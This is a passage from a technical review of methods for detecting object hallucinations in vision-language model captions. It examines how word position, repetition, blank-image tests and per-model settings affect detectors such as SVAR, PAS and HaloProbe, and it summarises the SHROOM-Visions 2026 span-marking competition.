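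Hallucinated segments are probably longer than normal ones, because false objects tend to come late. Hu and colleagues increase the difference by discarding all normal segments after the first false noun, because the caption may already have gone wrong by then. For example, a caption might have nouns at positions 10, 25, 40, 55 and 70, with those at 40 and 70 false. Discarding the real noun at 55 lowers the average position of the normal nouns from 30 to 17.5, while the false ones average 55. The detector's summaries can also reveal a segment's length, since the maximum of a feature tends to be higher over 60 tokens than over 20.

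In the appendix, Hu and colleagues vary the thresholds, remove individual features, transfer detectors between models and measure speed. But they don't compare segments of equal length or report a position baseline, so it is unclear how much of the AUROC of 91 comes from length. The finding that hallucinated segments show less attention to the text is similarly uncertain, and measuring total attention to the prefix would test it better.

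But dividing by length doesn't easily explain why the differences grow towards the noun. Suppose a normal noun follows 20 caption tokens, a hallucinated one follows 60, and 30% of every token's attention goes to the caption. Just before the nouns, the average attention per caption token is 0.015 and 0.005, a difference of 0.010. Ten tokens earlier, it is 0.030 and 0.006, a difference of 0.024. Dividing by length alone would therefore make the difference shrink towards the noun. The growth may reflect a real change as the hallucinated noun approaches, or the words just before nouns may be more alike than words further back, which would make any difference easier to detect.

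When the detector runs during generation, the position of the next noun isn't known yet, so it scores a window of recent tokens at every step. Its warnings trigger a correction method, which a later section covers. On 100 photographs, this correction was active for about 70% of the steps. A warning that is on for most of the caption may indicate a higher risk of ungrounded mentions, but it doesn't identify which mentions are ungrounded.

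### At the noun

When the model generates "tooth", the detector has its first direct evidence of which object is being named. The detector can use the attention and hidden state of "tooth" as soon as they are available, or wait for "brush" and average over both tokens.

Waiting for "brush" removes the ambiguity of "tooth", but "brush" may depend less on the image because the model can attend to "tooth" to complete the word. Suppose 25% of the attention at "tooth" goes to the image and 15% at "brush", for an average of 20%. A one-piece name such as "cup" with 25% would then appear better grounded than "toothbrush" just because it has fewer pieces.

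VisER did slightly better using the first token of an object's name than using an average over the whole name. Averaging could still help an attention-based detector, because it reduces noise in the attention weights.

Yang and colleagues calculate the Intrinsic Grounding Signature only after the model has written an object's complete name. As the model writes, a simple noun recogniser compares the text with a list of object names, checking multi-word names first so that it doesn't match "dog" in "hot dog". Even a complete name can be the start of a longer one, as "toothbrush" is in "toothbrush holder".

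A detector that waits for the full name can still act during generation, because the model can delete tokens and continue from an earlier point. A language model stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Since these vectors don't depend on later tokens, deleting the entries for "tooth" and "brush" returns the model to exactly where it was after "red". It can then generate a different word, though the computation for the two deleted tokens is wasted. If the interface holds back the last few tokens, the reader never sees the false name.

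However, the method of Yang and colleagues goes back only to the start of the object's name, so "next to the sink is a red" stays in the caption. If nothing red is next to the sink, no object name can make the phrase true. A reliable warning before "red" would avoid this problem.

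## Do the detectors respond to the image or to the position of the word?

Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption. Chen and colleagues found this in every model they tested on MSCOCO, and they suggest two possible reasons. A model may infer further objects from those it has already named, so errors become more likely as the text grows. It may also name the large, obvious objects first and the small ones, which are harder to recognise, last.

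The image may also lose influence as the caption gets longer. *NoLan* (2026) compares the predictions a model makes with and without the image, and reports that they become more similar later in the output. The trend is uneven, and the researchers infer the risk of hallucination from this similarity instead of checking it against labels.

Whatever the reason, the pattern makes detectors hard to evaluate. Any quantity that rises or falls steadily through a caption will separate hallucinated objects from real ones to some extent, even if it has nothing to do with the image. Position is therefore a possible confounder. Because it is related to both the signal and the errors, it can make the signal look more informative than it is.

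### Why attention changes with position

Detectors that add up attention are especially prone to this problem, because attention weights sum to one and every new caption token takes a share. Suppose that in one head, the exponentials of the attention scores add up to 50 for the image tokens and 40 for the start token and prompt together, and each caption token adds 1. With 10 caption tokens before the noun, the total is 100, so the image gets 50% of the attention and the caption 10%. With 60 caption tokens, the total is 150, so the image gets 33% and the caption 40%. SVAR, which adds up attention to the image, would fall by a third, and PAS, which adds up attention to the prefix, would quadruple, even though the noun matches the image as well as before.

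This may explain why Hoang-Xuan and colleagues found that attention to the prefix, the prompt, the image and the start token worked about equally well in the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, with AUROCs of 83 to 84. Chen and colleagues reached 83.4 on the same model using only the position of the word. All four attention totals may therefore mostly measure how much text comes before the word.

### When the average points the wrong way

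A word's position in the caption can reverse a comparison between hallucinated and correct mentions. In the following invented example, attention to the image is slightly higher for hallucinated mentions than for correct ones, both early and late in the caption.

| | Attention when early | Attention when late | Share of mentions that are early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mentions | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
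| Hallucinated mentions | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

The average for correct mentions is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26, and for hallucinated ones it is 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.16. Correct mentions have the higher average only because most of them are early, when all words attend more to the image. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

If every mention had exactly its group's attention, a detector that treats low attention as a warning sign would look useful over all mentions, with an AUROC of 0.64. But it would rank every pair wrongly among the early mentions alone, or the late ones alone. Using only position, and treating late mentions as risky, would give a higher AUROC of 0.80.

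*HaloProbe* reports this reversal in real captions. The researchers had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 5,000 MSCOCO photographs. For each object word, they took the attention to the 20 most attended image patches and averaged it over all heads in layers 5 to 18, the layers that SVAR uses. Over the whole dataset, attention to the image was higher for correct mentions, as in the SVAR results of Jiang and colleagues. At most individual positions, however, it was as high or higher for hallucinated mentions.

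Repetition is a second confounder. Captions often name a real object several times but usually name a hallucinated one only once, and the model attends more to the image at a first mention than at a repeat. Suppose that at some position in the caption, attention to the image is 0.20 for first mentions and 0.10 for repeats, whether or not the object is there. If 90% of the hallucinated mentions at that position are first mentions, but only 50% of the correct ones are, the average attention is 0.19 for hallucinated mentions and 0.15 for correct ones.

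This seems to be roughly what happens in LLaVA. Among first mentions at the same position, the difference in average attention to the image between correct and hallucinated objects largely disappeared. So average attention is of little use for detecting hallucination once position and repetition are held fixed.

Early and late layers also behave differently, which an average over all layers would hide. Among first mentions, attention to the image in the first ten layers falls quickly as the caption goes on and hardly differs between real and hallucinated objects. In the last ten layers, it stays fairly stable and is sometimes higher for hallucinated objects.

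These results are evidence against averages like SVAR, but not against attention in general, because the same paper's detector, covered below, gets most of its information from attention in individual heads.

### Position as a detector

Chen and colleagues built a position baseline, a detector that uses neither the image nor the content of the caption. An object's risk score is the number of tokens from the start of the caption to the first token of the object's name. A second version divides this number by the length of the caption. They scored only the first mention of each object, so repetition can't affect the results. The table gives averages over six models on 5,000 MSCOCO photographs, with hallucinated mentions as the positive class.

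| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 21.4 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 70.3 | 41.0 |
| Entropy | 71.9 | 42.2 |
| Contextual Lens | 73.2 | 43.4 |
| Internal Confidence | 76.2 | 48.1 |
| GLSim | 79.5 | 49.3 |
| Position | 79.7 | 45.5 |
| Position divided by caption length | 80.5 | 49.0 |
| PAS | 81.2 | 48.7 |
| SVAR | 81.3 | 50.4 |

The best detector, SVAR, is only 0.8 points of AUROC ahead of length-normalised position. On both LLaVA-1.5 models, length-normalised position beats all seven detectors. If anything, the comparison favours the detectors, because the researchers tuned some of the detectors' settings on 500 labelled photographs for models that the original papers hadn't covered, while position has no settings to tune. A caption's length isn't known until the model has finished it, so only position without length normalisation could be used during generation.

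The baseline is weaker on Objects365, a dataset with more object categories. Length-normalised position averages 66.5 there, compared with 71.4 for GLSim and 70.1 for SVAR. Chen and colleagues still call it competitive, but the best detector leads by 4.9 points, up from 0.8. Position strongly predicts CHAIR labels on MSCOCO, the dataset used in most of this research, but may be less predictive elsewhere.

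Labelling mistakes don't seem to explain the results. Chen and colleagues used a language model to remove words that don't refer to objects, such as "phone" in "phone number", and found much the same pattern. The pattern also held when they sampled captions randomly instead of using greedy decoding.

#### Similar scores or the same information?

Two detectors can have the same AUROC but make different mistakes, so the table doesn't show that SVAR or PAS measures position. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated each detector's rank correlation with position on LLaVA-1.5-13B. It was at least 0.70 for Contextual Lens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS, and at most 0.43 for Internal Confidence and the two confidence scores.

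Some correlation is unavoidable, because hallucinated objects really do come later. If a share $p$ of the objects are hallucinated and position has an AUROC of $A$, a perfect detector that gave one score to all hallucinated objects and another to all real ones would have a rank correlation with position of

$$\rho = \sqrt{12\,p\,(1-p)}\;(A - 0.5)$$

For LLaVA-1.5-13B, $p$ is 0.228 and $A$ is 0.832, so correct detection alone would produce a correlation of 0.48. The four detectors with correlations of 0.70 and above must therefore also follow position among objects with the same label.

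### Moving the object to the front

A correlation does not show whether position itself changes the score. A late word also has more text before it, and a detector might respond to the content of that text. Chen and colleagues separated position from content with two interventions on LLaVA-1.5-13B. They took objects mentioned in the fifth sentence of a caption or later and deleted all the complete sentences before the one with the object. This moves the object towards the front but also removes the earlier content. In the second intervention, they replaced each earlier sentence with a vague one of similar length, for example about the balance of the composition or the way the light falls. This removes most of the content and leaves the position nearly unchanged.

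If deleting the text lowers a detector's risk score by 1.00 and replacing it lowers the score by 0.07, the text's content accounts for 7% of the drop and its position for the other 93%. The table gives the actual results.

| Detector | Share of the drop that position explains |
|---|---|
| Contextual Lens | about 20% |
| GLSim | about 67% |
| SVAR | about 93% |
| PAS | about 98% |

Internal Confidence doesn't change, because in LLaVA it doesn't depend on the caption. The confidence scores mostly move in the opposite direction. Negative log-likelihood rises, and position alone explains about 46% of the rise.

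These percentages are shares of a change in the average score, not of a detector's accuracy. A detector's risk score could drift upwards by a fixed amount per token and still contain good information about the picture, in which case subtracting the drift would be enough to fix it. Most of the drop for Contextual Lens came from what the earlier sentences said, so its low percentage doesn't mean that it ignores the text.

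The vague replacement sentences also have some content, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They used ordinary sentences rather than blank filler so that the caption would still resemble natural language.

### Taking the photograph away

If a detector's information comes from position, it should work nearly as well without the photograph. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept each caption and its labels, replaced the photograph with a blank grey image and recalculated the scores. A detector that depends entirely on the photograph should then do no better than chance.

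Without the photograph, SVAR and PAS hardly changed on LLaVA-1.5-13B. PAS has the highest AUROC of the seven detectors on this model. Contextual Lens and GLSim fell to just above chance, while Internal Confidence and both confidence scores fell to chance or below it. In a similar test on the same model by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, VisER kept about a third of its margin above chance, which places it between these groups.

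SVAR barely responds to what the image shows because it adds up the attention that the image tokens receive, whatever they contain, and the tokens of a grey square can receive attention too. This total falls as the caption grows, for both the real image and the grey square.

It also makes sense that confidence scores below chance when a grey image replaces the photograph, because a word's probability then comes almost entirely from the text. The text often suggests the hallucinated objects, while many real objects were likely only because of the photograph. Without it, the hallucinated words can be more probable than the real ones, so a detector that treats probable words as real ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

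Passing this test shows that a score depends on the picture, but not that it depends on the object in question. Negative log-likelihood, for example, passes but is still a poor detector. Failing is more informative, because if a detector does equally well when the picture is replaced by a grey square, its success on ordinary photographs is no evidence that it responds to what they show.

#### Which errors do internal signals find?

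Chen and colleagues also used their grey-image test to sort the hallucinations into language-based errors, which the model still predicts without the photograph, and image-sensitive ones. They then measured how well each detector found each kind.

On language-based errors, all five detectors that use internal signals did better than the confidence scores, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. Word position also did better than confidence. On image-sensitive errors, confidence matched the best internal detector and beat some of the others by up to 0.11.

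Chen and colleagues conclude that internal signals outperform confidence because they are better at detecting language-based errors. This describes the results correctly, but the way they sorted the errors also puts confidence at a disadvantage. They define a language-based error as a wrong word that the text alone makes the most probable. Such a word will usually have a high probability with the photograph as well, so confidence is bound to miss many of these errors. Image-sensitive errors have less support from the text, so confidence is more likely to detect them.

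An error in which the model misrecognises an object, such as calling a motorcycle seat a "handbag", is likely to be image-sensitive. For image-sensitive errors, detectors with access to attention and hidden states did little better than those using token probabilities. This fits the earlier point that image tokens can themselves contain the mistake.

### Changing the order of the objects

A word's position works as a detector only as long as models name the obvious objects first. Chen and colleagues tested the reverse order by asking the models to begin with the smallest and least obvious things in the picture and leave the most prominent ones until the end. They note that someone might well want such a description, for example from an assistive tool for people with impaired vision. To keep the comparison fair, they scored only objects that the model named in both its ordinary caption and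 the new one.

With this prompt, LLaVA-1.5-13B hallucinated much earlier in its captions. SVAR and PAS fell to nearly random performance, and Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim now outperformed them. Position did no better than the confidence scores. The ranking on ordinary captions therefore did not reliably predict which detectors would keep working.

This is the most direct evidence that the shortcut matters to users, because nothing about the input is artificial and only the request has changed, not the photographs or the model. A developer who chose PAS for its score of 83.4 on ordinary captions of MSCOCO photographs would have had an almost useless detector for the new request.

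By contrast, when the prompt asks for the most obvious objects first, position remains a strong predictor. Averaged over the six models, length-normalised position scored 81.8, against 81.7 for PAS, the best of the detectors. The figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B are identical to those for the original prompt in every column. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model isn't very sensitive to the wording, but an exact match over thousands of captions could also mean that both tables used the same captions. Without this model, position and PAS both average 81.2.

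### What do the detectors add to position?

A detector that follows position closely might still contain other information. To test this, Chen and colleagues combined the scores with logistic regression, starting with position and adding the detectors in groups. They trained the combinations on 5,000 photographs and tested them on another 5,000. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

| Scores in the combination | AUPRC |
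|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| + Internal Confidence | 0.66 |
| + negative log-likelihood and entropy | 0.71 |

SVAR and PAS add almost nothing to position. Length-normalised position alone has an AUPRC of 0.56, higher than a combination of plain position, SVAR and PAS. So SVAR and PAS carry little information beyond their drift, at least on this model. The other groups each add between 0.05 and 0.08 AUPRC, including Contextual Lens and GLSim, despite their strong correlation with position.

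The confidence scores, added last, contribute 0.05 beyond what the other five detectors provide, even though they are the weakest detectors on their own and need no access to the model's internals. The gain from each group depends on the order in which the researchers added them, so it doesn't measure how informative the group is on its own. For example, the gain attributed to position might have gone to SVAR if SVAR had been added first.

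The full combination reached an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for position. It outperformed each individual detector on this model, but it is the only method that needs labelled captions for training.

### Separating position from the internal signals

Position predicts hallucination in ordinary captions, so responding to these results by removing it as a nuisance variable would discard useful information if the captions don't change. *HaloProbe* instead proposes a detector that estimates the information from position separately from the other evidence and then combines the two.

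The detector uses 4,102 numbers per mention when it runs on LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each of the 1,024 heads, it calculates the average and entropy of the 20 highest attention weights on the image, both when the model is about to write the word and one step later. The other six are three numbers from the output scores, the word's position and two measures of repetition.

A small neural network uses these numbers to estimate $f$, the probability that an object mention is correct. The researchers train it on rebalanced data in which, for any given position and number of repetitions, half of the mentions are correct and half are hallucinated. Position alone then doesn't predict the label, so the network has to learn from the internal signals. A second, simpler network estimates $g$, the probability that a mention is correct given only its position and repetition. It learns from the original data, where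 early and repeated mentions are usually correct.

Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two. Because the classes are balanced during training, $f/(1-f)$ estimates how much more likely the internal signals are for a correct mention than for a hallucinated one. Multiplying this by the odds from position and repetition, $g/(1-g)$, gives the odds that the mention is correct. Converting back to a probability gives

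$$p(\text{correct}) = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the internal signals give $f = 0.7$ and the object comes early in the caption, so $g = 0.9$. The numerator is 0.63 and the denominator is 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so the result is 0.95. If the same signals came late in the caption, where $g$ might be 0.5, the result would be 0.70.

#### How much of its accuracy comes from position?

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the full detector had an AUROC of 93.5. Position and repetition alone reached 81.7, and the internal signals alone reached 92.1. These figures don't show whether the detector responds to the image or to the position of the word, because the internal signals can also reveal position, as the example with the growing caption showed. A network given thousands of attention values could learn to infer position from them.

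Testing on rebalanced data avoids this problem because position no longer predicts the label, whether the network receives position directly or infers it from attention. The researchers ran this test only for $f$.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 89.8 | 92.2 |
| Balanced | Original | 87.2 | 92.3 |
| Original | Balanced | 72.5 | 87.6 |
| Balanced | Balanced | 77.6 | 87.7 |

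An AUROC of 87.7 is good evidence that attention in individual heads, together with the output scores, contains information about whether the object is present beyond what the word's position provides. The drop from 92.3 suggests that position accounts for a modest part of the performance on ordinary captions.

Training on balanced data barely affects the ranking, since the network trained on the original data reaches 87.6 on the same test, but it improves accuracy by about five points. Most of the benefit may come from a better threshold. The choice of features seems to matter more than the training method.

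In their hardest test, the researchers reversed the usual order by selecting hallucinated mentions from token positions 10 to 30 and correct ones from positions 110 to 130. Averaged over the two groups, the full detector classified 62.3% of the mentions correctly, which is better than the 52.7% for a network trained in the ordinary way but not much better than guessing.

The formula probably causes some of these errors. Suppose a hallucinated object is mentioned very early, where $g$ is 0.95, and the internal signals correctly give it a low score, $f = 0.2$. The combined probability that the mention is correct is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.04), or 0.83, because position outweighs the internal signals. Testing $f$ alone on these mentions would show how often this happens.

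Because $f$ and $g$ are separate, the detector could be repaired if a new prompt changes the order in which a model names objects. One could keep $f$ and re-estimate $g$ from a small number of labelled captions, since fitting two inputs takes far fewer labels than fitting 4,102.

### Comparing mentions at similar positions

Yang and colleagues tested whether position or object category could explain the Intrinsic Grounding Signature, their pattern of attention to the image and the start token across heads. Category matters because models hallucinate some objects more often than others. If a model often invents cups and rarely invents giraffes, a detector can do fairly well just by recognising the word. Controlling only for position would miss this shortcut, and so would the grey-image test, because it leaves the caption's words in place.

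A classifier that used only position and category had an AUROC of 0.794. The signature's AUROC was 0.935, and adding position and category didn't change it. When Yang and colleagues compared only mentions from the same category and a similar position, the signature still reached 0.882. It therefore kept 88% of its margin above chance, so the detector is unlikely to be measuring mainly position or which words models tend to hallucinate.

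How much this rules out depends on how finely they divided the positions. For example, if one group covered tokens 41 to 80, the hallucinated mentions in it would still tend to be nearer to 80, which could raise the signature's score. The division may have been coarse. Position and category together scored 0.794, while position alone scores 0.834 on LLaVA-1.5-7B in the study by Chen and colleagues, and adding category should have raised the score. But the two studies may also differ in which mentions they count, for example in how they treat repeats.

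The result is close to *HaloProbe*'s 87.7 on balanced data, although the two teams used different features and controlled for position differently. Both analyzed each head separately, which seems to preserve information that averaging loses. By contrast, the average image attention that Yang and colleagues measured had an AUROC of 0.811, slightly lower than Chen and colleagues obtained from position alone.

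Neither control addresses lucky guesses, because the labels still record only whether the object is there.

### Which detectors have passed which tests?

The table brings the tests together. The first six rows come from Chen and colleagues. In these rows, the first column shows averages over six models, and the other results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B. A dash means that the studies covered here don't include the test.

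| Detector | Beats position on ordinary captions? | Score stays mostly independent of position? | Loses its accuracy with a blank image? | Works when small objects come first? | Works among mentions at similar positions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood, entropy | No | Partly | Yes | At least as well as position | – |
| Internal Confidence | No | Yes, by design | Yes | Better than SVAR and PAS | – |
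| Contextual Lens | No | Mostly | Mostly | Better than SVAR and PAS | – |
| GLSim | No | No | Mostly | Better than SVAR and PAS | – |
| SVAR | By 0.8 points | No | No | No | – |
| PAS | By 0.7 points | No | No | No | – |
| VisER | – | – | Partly | – | – |
| *HaloProbe* | Yes, 93.5 to 81.7 | – | – | – | Yes, 87.7 |
| Intrinsic Grounding Signature | Yes, 93.5 to 79.4 | – | – | – | Yes, 88.2 |

The two detectors that clearly beat position both learn from labelled mentions, and neither has a result for the blank image or for captions that begin with small objects. The caption test would be more useful, provided researchers trained the detectors on ordinary captions and did not adjust them afterwards. The poor result on reversed positions suggests that *HaloProbe*'s combined score would get worse in this test, while the signature's performance at matched positions gives some reason to expect a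 smaller drop.

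## Do the findings hold for newer models and for claims other than object names?

Much of the evidence so far comes from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, describing MSCOCO photographs in which CHAIR can check 80 categories of object. This evidence can refute a general claim. For example, SVAR works almost as well on LLaVA-1.5-13B when a grey square replaces the photograph, which shows that high attention to the image doesn't always mean grounding. The evidence is weaker support for positive claims, such as that certain layers collect visual evidence or that one detector is the best, because these may be true only of LLaVA.

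Averaging over the six models in the main comparison by Chen and colleagues is of limited help because three of them, both LLaVA-1.5 versions and InstructBLIP, use the same language model, Vicuna. Hallucinated objects come late in captions from all six models, but the pattern is strongest in the three that use Vicuna.

### Detectors on newer models

The table gives AUROCs on MSCOCO for the six models and two newer versions that Chen and colleagues added. The last column is the position baseline, divided by caption length.

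| Model | Internal Confidence | Contextual Lens | GLSim | SVAR | PAS | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.6 | 79.3 | 83.5 | 81.1 | 84.0 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.8 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.1 | 86.7 | 86.3 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.1 | 69.6 | 79.2 | 81.0 | 78.8 | 77.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.8 | 65.2 | 74.6 | 77.4 | 78.3 | 77.2 |
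| Qwen3VL-8B | 69.1 | 67.4 | 64.7 | 79.3 | 77.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.2 | 69.8 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 78.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 69.8 | 53.9 | 80.2 | 76.2 | 74.9 | 72.7 |

Every detector has a lower average on the last five models than on the three with Vicuna. SVAR drops the least, by about 5 points, and Contextual Lens drops the most, by nearly 18. On Gemma, Contextual Lens is barely better than chance.

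Position loses 10 points. It beats all five detectors on average on the Vicuna models, but falls behind SVAR and PAS on the others. The best detector's lead over position shrank from 5.1 points on Qwen3VL to 1.4 on Qwen3.5, and from 3.2 on InternVL2 to 1.1 on InternVL3.5, so not every new release makes position matter less.

Label errors may explain a little of the general decline. CHAIR labels about 25% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's objects as hallucinated, compared with 15% of Gemma's. If it wrongly labels 3% of real objects as hallucinated, then about 9% of LLaVA's hallucinated labels are wrong, and about 18% of Gemma's. If these mistakes are random, a detector with a true AUROC of 90 would score 86 on LLaVA and 83 on Gemma. The same rate of labelling mistakes lowers the measured AUROC more when a model hallucinates less, but this three-point difference is much smaller than most of the drops in the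 table.

#### Why does the same detector work on one model and fail on another?

A detector could fail on a model because of how the model writes captions or because of how it represents images and words. To separate these causes, Chen and colleagues had one model write a caption and another process it, then calculated detector scores from the second model's internal signals. They tried every pairing of LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen3VL, InternVL2 and Gemma. Contextual Lens did worst with Gemma's hidden states and GLSim did worst with Qwen3VL's, whichever model wrote the caption. The researchers don't draw strong conclusions, but the results suggest that the representations matter more than the captions.

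It is still unclear which properties of the representations matter. The models process images differently. In Qwen3VL, the number of image tokens varies with the image's size, while most of the other models resize every image to produce a fixed number of tokens. InstructBLIP uses the prompt when it computes the image representations. Chen and colleagues suggest that language also influences InternVL2's image representations before they reach the language model, which might explain why Internal Confidence agrees more with the other internal detectors on InstructBLIP and InternVL2. If the prompt can influence the image tokens, asking about a toothbrush might make them look more like a toothbrush. A prompt that only asks for a description carries less of this risk.

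On Gemma, GLSim scores 80.2 and Contextual Lens 53.9, which is odd because both compare hidden states by cosine similarity. Contextual Lens uses only the single best match, so one image token that resembles every word could distort its scores. GLSim averages over several tokens and adds a score for similarity to the prompt. Checking whether the same few image tokens repeatedly give the best match would test this explanation.

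The best detector settings also differ between models. PAS uses the first layer, layer 0, in all three Vicuna models, but the best layer in the tuning data was 14 for Qwen3VL, 9 for InternVL2 and Gemma, 2 for Qwen3.5 and 35 for InternVL3.5. For SVAR, layers 2 to 5 replaced layers 5 to 18 in Qwen3.5. The best settings also changed with the photographs. On Objects365, the best layer for PAS in Qwen3VL was 34 instead of 14. Chen and colleagues chose these settings on only 500 labelled photographs, so some of the differences may be noise. Even so, if the best layer isn't known in advance, a detector that "needs no training" still needs labelled examples to choose it.

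Settings may also explain why two teams ranked Contextual Lens and GLSim differently. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found Contextual Lens 10 points ahead on InternVL3, while Chen and colleagues found GLSim 9 to 10 points ahead on both the earlier InternVL2 and the later InternVL3.5. It would be strange if the order reversed only for InternVL3.

#### Do attention scores still follow position?

The previous section's worst results for SVAR and PAS came from LLaVA-1.5-13B, and they only partly hold for other models. Both detectors also stay accurate with a blank image on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP. But a blank image makes SVAR less accurate on Qwen3VL and Gemma, and PAS less accurate on InternVL2, so in those cases the scores do depend on the photograph. On these three models, adding SVAR and PAS to position also improves detection substantially, while on LLaVA-1.5-13B it made almost no difference.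 When the prompt asks for small objects first, the detectors lose less of their accuracy on these three models than on the Vicuna models.

Deleting the sentences before an object also changes the scores less on these models. The change is similarly small in Qwen3.5, but Chen and colleagues point out that the position score also changes less in that model, so the relative dependence is about as strong as before. In InternVL3.5, the changes are larger than in InternVL2. Attention can therefore contain information about the image in some newer models, but finding out which ones requires repeating the tests on each model.

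All eight models are small and open, with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Chen and colleagues note that the most capable models may hallucinate at different rates. The detectors' accuracy could differ too, and the results vary too much between small models to predict it reliably.

### When only part of a phrase is grounded

If the bathroom caption mentions "a red toothbrush" but the toothbrush in the picture is blue, CHAIR still counts the mention as correct because the object is there. The model may well have used the bristles and handle to name the toothbrush, and only the color is wrong. A phrase can therefore contain several claims, each with its own source, and a single score for the noun can't cover them all.

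| Claim | How it can be false although the objects are there | A change to the image that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| "a red toothbrush" | The toothbrush is blue | Recolour the toothbrush |
| "two toothbrushes" | There is only one | Add or remove a toothbrush |
| "a toothbrush next to the sink" | The toothbrush is on a shelf | Move the toothbrush |
| "a man brushing his teeth" | The man is only holding the toothbrush | Change the position of his hand |

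These changes extend the idea of object dependence. If the model still writes "red" after someone recolours a red toothbrush blue, the toothbrush's colour didn't produce the word. Lucky guesses are possible here too. A model that calls every banana yellow will usually be right, but it will be wrong about green ones.

Checking whether the image tokens contain the right word is less useful for claims about attributes and relations. A red towel could support the word "red" when the model is describing a toothbrush, just as a green jacket supported the wrong answer about hair in the example from Phukan and colleagues. When a relation is false, the image tokens may still represent both objects correctly. A detector may also have to wait until the model has written "toothbrush" to check whether "red" applies to it, because the adjective alone doesn't identify the object.

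The labels can also miss counting errors. If the photograph shows one person, and the caption describes one person on the left and another on the right, CHAIR counts both mentions as correct because "person" is in the annotations.

### Marking the false words

A recent competition tested detectors on a wider range of claims. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on 27 teams whose systems had to mark the false parts of answers about images. Given the image, the question and the answer, the systems estimated the probability that each character of the answer was part of an error. They also had to assign each error to one of five types: invention, mischaracterisation of something visible, misread text, miscounting or other. In an example from *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), the answer for a picture of three apples is "There are five apples and a banana".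 "Five" is a miscount and "a banana" is an invention, while "apples" is correct.

The dataset has 20,000 answers in English, French, Italian and Chinese. Five VLMs, including Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and the larger Gemma3-27B, wrote 18,400 of them, and people wrote the other 1,600 with deliberate errors. Many of the questions are meant to provoke mistakes. Some contain a false premise, and others are about unusual objects, such as a three-legged cat, where guessing from what is typical gives the wrong answer.

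According to *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026), mischaracterisation makes up 44.1% of the error labels in the English training data and invention 40.4%. The largest group of errors therefore concerns things visible in the image, so checking whether the object is present would miss them. The shares may differ in ordinary captions, because the questions were provocative and a language model preselected about half of the training answers to balance the error types. The competition also has no separate error type for relations or actions, so it can't show how well detectors handle these.

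#### How good are the detectors?

Three main scores compare the system's marks with those of human annotators. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of characters that both marked, divided by the number that either marked. In the apple example, the annotators mark 12 characters, "five" and "a banana". A system that marks "five apples" and misses the banana shares 4 of 19 characters with them, for an IoU of 0.21. The second score is the rank correlation between the system's probabilities and the share of annotators who marked each character. The third, which determines leaderboard rank, averages this correlation over the error types, so systems also have to identify the error type correctly.

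The best English system had an IoU of 0.486, a correlation of 0.554 and a correlation by error type of 0.433. These scores aren't comparable with AUROCs for object mentions, since finding the exact boundaries of an error is a different task from ranking nouns by risk. The team ranking is also uncertain, as the top English team's rank had a 95% interval from 1 to 10 when Vázquez and colleagues resampled the test data.

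SpanCalib-VLM had an IoU of 0.255 and a correlation of 0.321 in English. Abebe and Moslem (2026), in *SpanCalib-VLM*, combine two models. One is a tagger that gives each piece of text a probability $P$ of being false. The other is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-4B that lists the false passages, which gives each character a mark $M$ of 1 or 0. The final score is

$$0.55\,P + 0.45\,M$$

A system that marked nothing scored 0.155 on all three measures. It gets 1 for every answer without errors and 0 for the rest, so 0.155 is the share of error-free answers. If SpanCalib-VLM did as well on error-free answers in the test as it had on the validation data (0.913), its average IoU on the answers with errors was only about 0.13.

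The system's overall IoU had been 0.391 on the validation data. Much of the drop in the test comes from a different mix of answers, though Abebe and Moslem present it as a problem of generalising to new data. The validation scores imply that about 27% of the validation answers were error-free, compared with 15.5% in the test. If the validation data had contained only 15.5% error-free answers, the same system would have scored about 0.31 on it, which accounts for roughly three fifths of the drop.

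#### How much do detectors learn from the text alone?

On the validation data, giving SpanCalib-VLM's tagger the image raised its correlation only from 0.368 to 0.369 and its IoU from 0.312 to 0.326. Removing the image from the tagger also made almost no difference to the full system, although the Qwen model still received the image. Abebe and Moslem acknowledge that the tagger relies more on patterns in the text than on visual grounding.

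Two systems that never used the image, from the teams USP and L1cache, scored slightly higher than SpanCalib-VLM in the English test, with IoUs of 0.280 and 0.262. The differences are well within the uncertainty, but a system with access to the image should have had a clear advantage. Many errors in this dataset may be detectable from the text alone, for example when an answer is based on a false assumption in the question. A text-only baseline is therefore as useful here as the position baseline is for captions.

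The human-written answers also help because test data from particular models soon becomes outdated. In English, teams ranked by correlation came in a similar order on human-written errors and on randomly chosen model answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The rank correlation fell to 0.68 when the error type also counted. Human-written errors therefore seem reasonable for comparing detectors across generations of models, though not a complete substitute for new model outputs.

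### Long reasoning and cited regions

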